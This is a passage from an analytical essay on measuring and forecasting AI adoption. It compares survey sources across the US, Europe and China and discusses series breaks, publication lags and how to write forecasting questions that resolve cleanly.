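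Microsoft's figures include students and others without jobs, but that can't plausibly explain why the two sources disagree. In the worker survey, Americans used AI more than the French outside work as well as at work. In both countries, about 70% of people aged 15 to 64 have a job. Even if French workers used AI as much as American workers, the rate among people without jobs would have to be 55 points higher in France than in the United States to produce Microsoft's gap. Microsoft's French figure is therefore probably too high relative to its American one.

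The evidence on AI use by firms has shifted toward Europe. EU and American firms were roughly level in 2025, but three national statistical offices have since reported increases in the 2026 enterprise survey. In Germany the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland it rose 17 points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026), and in Latvia it rose from 12.2% to 18.5% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

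The rates in the three countries grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Similar growth would have raised the EU rate from 20% to between 28% and 30%. The BTOS rate was about 19% in March 2026. Including firms where only individual workers used AI for their own tasks, in the same proportion as at the turn of the year, raises it to about 24%. The adoption rate was therefore probably a few points higher among European firms than American ones by the spring of 2026. The European list of technologies could explain a gap that small, and three countries are a weak basis for an EU estimate.

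AI adoption among German firms rose 11 points, but in the worker survey the share of Germans using AI for their jobs barely rose between mid-2025 and early 2026. Both can be right, because a company counts as an adopter once one department starts using AI, even if most of its staff do not.

The United States leads on measures of depth of use. The share of working hours spent using AI was between about two and more than three times as high there as in the European countries surveyed. Bick and colleagues also asked AI users how much time AI had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the time saved was 2.3% of working time in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the European countries. The American lead is smaller in time saved than in hours of use. German, French and Italian workers reported more time saved per hour with AI than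 Americans did, perhaps because light users start with the tasks where AI helps most.

The depth of AI adoption also differs by type of use. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that image recognition and process automation are the AI uses most strongly linked to labour productivity in European countries. The link may not be causal, but an adoption rate doesn't reflect it, because the rate counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has automated its invoices.

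Paid subscriptions are another indicator of depth of use. Microsoft reports that South Korea had become the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions, after the United States, but the same document ranks South Korea 18th and the United States 24th for AI use. Population explains part of the American total but little of the Korean one, since many more populous countries have fewer subscribers.

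The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking. The typical business there that paid for an AI tool spent 268 dirhams (about $73) a month on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to an IT Business Net press release, *The UAE's AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026). That would cover three or four people at $20 per subscription. The press release is weak evidence, and we would need the same figure for American businesses to tell which country's firms use AI more deeply.

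### The United States against China

China has far more AI users than the United States, and the United States spends far more on AI.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI monthly, end of 2025 | about 28% | 28–33% | Roughly level |
| Number of those users | about 60 million | 270–320 million | China |
| Spending on AI servers and storage, first quarter of 2026 | $67.9 billion | $7.8 billion | United States |
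| The same per inhabitant | about $200 | about $6 | United States |
| Sales of model developers | $50 billion (OpenAI alone, annualized, late 2026) | about $13 billion (2025) | United States |
| Tokens processed per day | no national total | over 30 trillion (June 2025) | Unknown |
| Share of firms using AI | 17–23% (late 2025) | no comparable figure | Unknown |

The first row can't support a ranking in either direction, because the American figure is Microsoft's and probably too low.

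Sales and server spending both overstate the American lead in use, because American developers and data centres also serve customers abroad. But server spending per inhabitant differs about 35-fold, and the gap would still be about 18-fold even if half of American capacity served foreigners. American computing capacity would allow much heavier use, although a large part of it goes to training new models.

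Token counts come closest to measuring the amount of AI work, but they are hard to compare across countries. A small model that sorts customer complaints and a large one that writes software can both process a million tokens at very different costs. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different counts.

One company's chatbot traffic can't be used as a national total. ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. If each message and its answer took 1,000 tokens, ChatGPT would have processed 2.6 trillion tokens a day worldwide, less than a tenth of the Chinese figure. China would look far ahead in this comparison only because its total includes AI that businesses run inside their own software. A fair comparison would need totals for the same month from every large American provider, including business use but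 counting only requests made inside the United States.

Depth of use can also grow much faster than breadth. Software projects on GitHub accepted 83,000 code changes made with the help of AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase, according to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Over roughly the same period, the worldwide AI User Share rose by less than a fifth, from 15.1% to 17.8%. The agents' starting point was very low and coding is an unusual use, but a forecaster who watched only the share of people using AI would have missed this growth.

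### Composite indices

A composite index combines many indicators, such as research papers, investment, skills and laws, into one score for each country. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, ranks 36 mostly rich and upper-middle-income countries. Misra and colleagues' own top five all appear in the top 20 of several such indices, which they find reassuring. This is weak evidence, though, because 20 places are more than half of Stanford's list, and most of the five are rich countries that would do well on almost any such index.

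The order of the top countries depends on how much weight the index's designers give each indicator. The scores below are based on three measures already discussed, with the highest country set to 100 on each. The figure for the Emirates' server spending is an assumption.

| | United States | China | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI servers | 100 | 11 | 5 |
| Number of AI users | 21 | 100 | 2 |
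| Share of people using AI | 44 | 48 | 100 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 55 | 53 | 36 |
| **Index with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%** | 47 | 65 | 27 |
| **Index with weights of 20%, 20% and 60%** | 51 | 51 | 61 |

Each set of weights puts a different country first, though the data are the same. No statistical test can show which weights are right, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone interested in whether ordinary people benefit from AI has good reason to prefer the third set, while a defence ministry might choose the first. Both would find the separate indicators more useful than the total.

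### Extrapolating across a series break

In November 2025, the wording change in the BTOS raised the reported rate from about 10% to 17.3%. A forecaster then predicting the rate a year later could have extrapolated in at least three ways.

| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Draw a line through the September and November 2025 results | about 61% |
| Continue the old series from 10%, at 3.9 points a year | about 15% |
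| Continue the new series from its growth up to March 2026 | about 22% |
| Actual rate | 25.0% |

The first method counts the effect of the change in wording as two months of growth and repeats that growth six times. The second has roughly the right trend but the wrong level. The third needs a few months of new data and still misses the faster growth in the autumn, but its error is 3 points, compared with 36 for the first.

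A break in a series distorts a forecasting question more when the question names a threshold. Suppose a question in mid-2025 had asked whether the BTOS rate would pass 15% by the end of the year. The rate was just under 10% and rising by about 4 points a year, so a good forecaster would have put the chance at a few per cent. The rate did pass 15%, because the Census Bureau rewrote its questionnaire. The forecaster would have scored badly despite judging business adoption correctly, while anyone who had heard about the planned change would have scored well.

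### Changes within a series

Differences between two publishers' levels include the difference between their errors. If each measured rate is the true rate plus an error, then

difference between two sources = true difference + (error of A − error of B)

change within one source = true change + (error later − error earlier)

When a publisher keeps the same question and the same kind of sample, the two errors in the second line are usually similar and mostly cancel. Different publishers' errors seldom cancel. For example, EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and mid-sized European companies used AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns or monitors work). Comparing this with Eurostat's 20% for 2025 would suggest that AI use had doubled in a year, but the three countries that have repeated Eurostat's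 own question show growth of 40% to 50%.

South Korea's AI User Share in Microsoft's data is an example of a figure whose change is more trustworthy than its level. It rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, when the country ranked 12th, according to RYT9. The true share could be 30% or 50%, but a constant error in the device or phone factor would not produce a gain four times as large as the world's.

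Even an official series can change its definitions while keeping the same title. Bick and colleagues confirm that the EU survey added an eighth technology in 2025, AI that generates pictures, video or sound, so part of that year's increase probably came from the longer list. Statistics Finland adopted a new industry classification with its 2026 results, which affects forecasts for a single sector more than forecasts of the national rate.

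Errors may also grow with the adoption rate. A survey that always finds half the true rate will also find half the true increase in percentage points, but the proportional increase will be correct. Forecasters who combine sources should therefore compare proportional growth as well as percentage-point changes.

Proportional growth cannot continue for long, however. At the same pace, Finland's 55% would become 80% in 2027 and 116% in 2028. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the standard version of this curve, the odds of adoption grow by a constant factor:

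odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the adoption rate. From 2025 to 2026, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.6 in Latvia, 1.7 in Germany and 2.0 in Finland. Applying these factors to the EU's 2025 odds of 0.25 gives a rate of 29% to 33% for 2026, slightly above the 28% to 30% from simple proportions. Eurostat published its 2025 rate in December 2025, so we can probably check this forecast against its next figure within weeks. A result below 28% would mean that the countries without early results grew more slowly than these three.

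### Publication lags

The newest figures for two countries often describe different years.

| Source | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | every two weeks | within weeks |
| AI User Share | second quarter of 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Seven-country worker survey | January–February 2026 | April 2026 |
| EU enterprise survey | first quarter of 2025 | December 2025 |
| Eurofound's working conditions survey | 2024 | April 2026 |

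The Microsoft release date comes from IT之家. Lags matter most when adoption is growing fast. Finland's rate rose 17 points in a year, so a result published nine months after the survey may already be about 13 points too low. Comparing it with a BTOS result from the previous month would favour the United States only because the BTOS data are newer.

Sites that republish data add further delay. Our World in Data last updated its chart of Microsoft's data in April 2026, a month before Microsoft published its estimates for the first quarter, and planned the next update for October. A forecaster who used the chart in August would have been using 2025 data.

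### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

A forecasting question resolves cleanly if any two people who read the same data months later would agree on the answer. "Will 40% of US firms use AI by the end of 2027?" fails this test because the Atlanta Fed's figure was already at least 40% in 2025, while the BTOS rate was 25% a year later. The question needs five more details.

| Detail | Vague version | Precise version |
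|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of firms using AI | The BTOS national rate for AI use in any business function |
| Period | By the end of 2027 | The average of the last six two-week rounds of 2027 |
| Source | Media reports | The Census Bureau's own data, as first published |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 March 2028 |
| Change of wording | Not mentioned | The last six rounds under the old wording count |

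Six rounds cover all six of the survey's panels once, which evens out the swings from one panel to the next.

The source named in a forecasting question needs care because secondary publications introduce errors. A question on whether the Emirates' AI User Share had passed 72% by the second quarter of 2026 would resolve as yes if the judge used RYT9 but as no if the judge used IT之家, which repeated the previous quarter's figure. Adding "as first published" to the question prevents a later revision from changing the result.

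If a survey changes its wording before a forecast is due, settling the forecast on the last rounds with the old wording keeps the measure constant but may end the forecast a year early, when the rate is lower. Cancelling the question avoids that bias but wastes the forecasters' work. Either rule is acceptable if everyone knows it beforehand. The question writer should also define what counts as a change, since the Census Bureau's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 barely changed the results.

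Forecasting questions about annual surveys need to distinguish the survey year from the publication year. "The EU rate for 2026" refers to firms' answers in early 2026, which Eurostat publishes around December. A surge in AI use in autumn 2026 would therefore first appear in the 2027 survey.

### Is revenue a better target than adoption?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

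Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had expected AI models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they scored 94% by September.

Revenue has advantages over adoption as a forecasting target. It has no upper limit, whereas adoption rates eventually stop moving, as McKinsey's did at 88% and 89%. It also rises when existing customers use AI more, so it reflects depth of use. Companies report it under accounting rules that change less often than survey questions.

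The figures in Todd's example lacked that protection, because OpenAI's reported annualized revenue fell by $20 billion in October, when news outlets switched from gross to net figures. If the July total included the same $20 billion, the comparable figure would have been about $80 billion, and the two companies would not yet have passed $90 billion. They would have needed to grow 13% in the remaining five months to pass it, so the superforecasters were very probably still too low, though by less than in the headline comparison.

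Adoption has been easier to predict. The share of American firms that said they planned to use AI was close to the BTOS adoption rate six months later. This is partly because an adoption rate can change little in six months, as it doesn't rise when firms that already use AI use much more of it. An accurate forecast of adoption may therefore be less informative than a mediocre forecast of a measure that changes faster.

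Revenue can't replace adoption in comparisons between countries. A developer's worldwide sales don't show where its customers are, and American developers' revenue would rise if European firms started using AI more. Falling prices can also hide growth, because if the price per token halves and customers use twice as many tokens, revenue stays the same. Revenue is the better target for forecasting how fast the AI business grows, while an official survey that keeps the same method is better for forecasting whether European firms stay ahead of American ones in adoption.

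A forecasting question about revenue needs to be as precise as one about adoption. It should name a calendar quarter in a company's published accounts, avoid annualized figures from news reports, and state whether sales through partners count in full.
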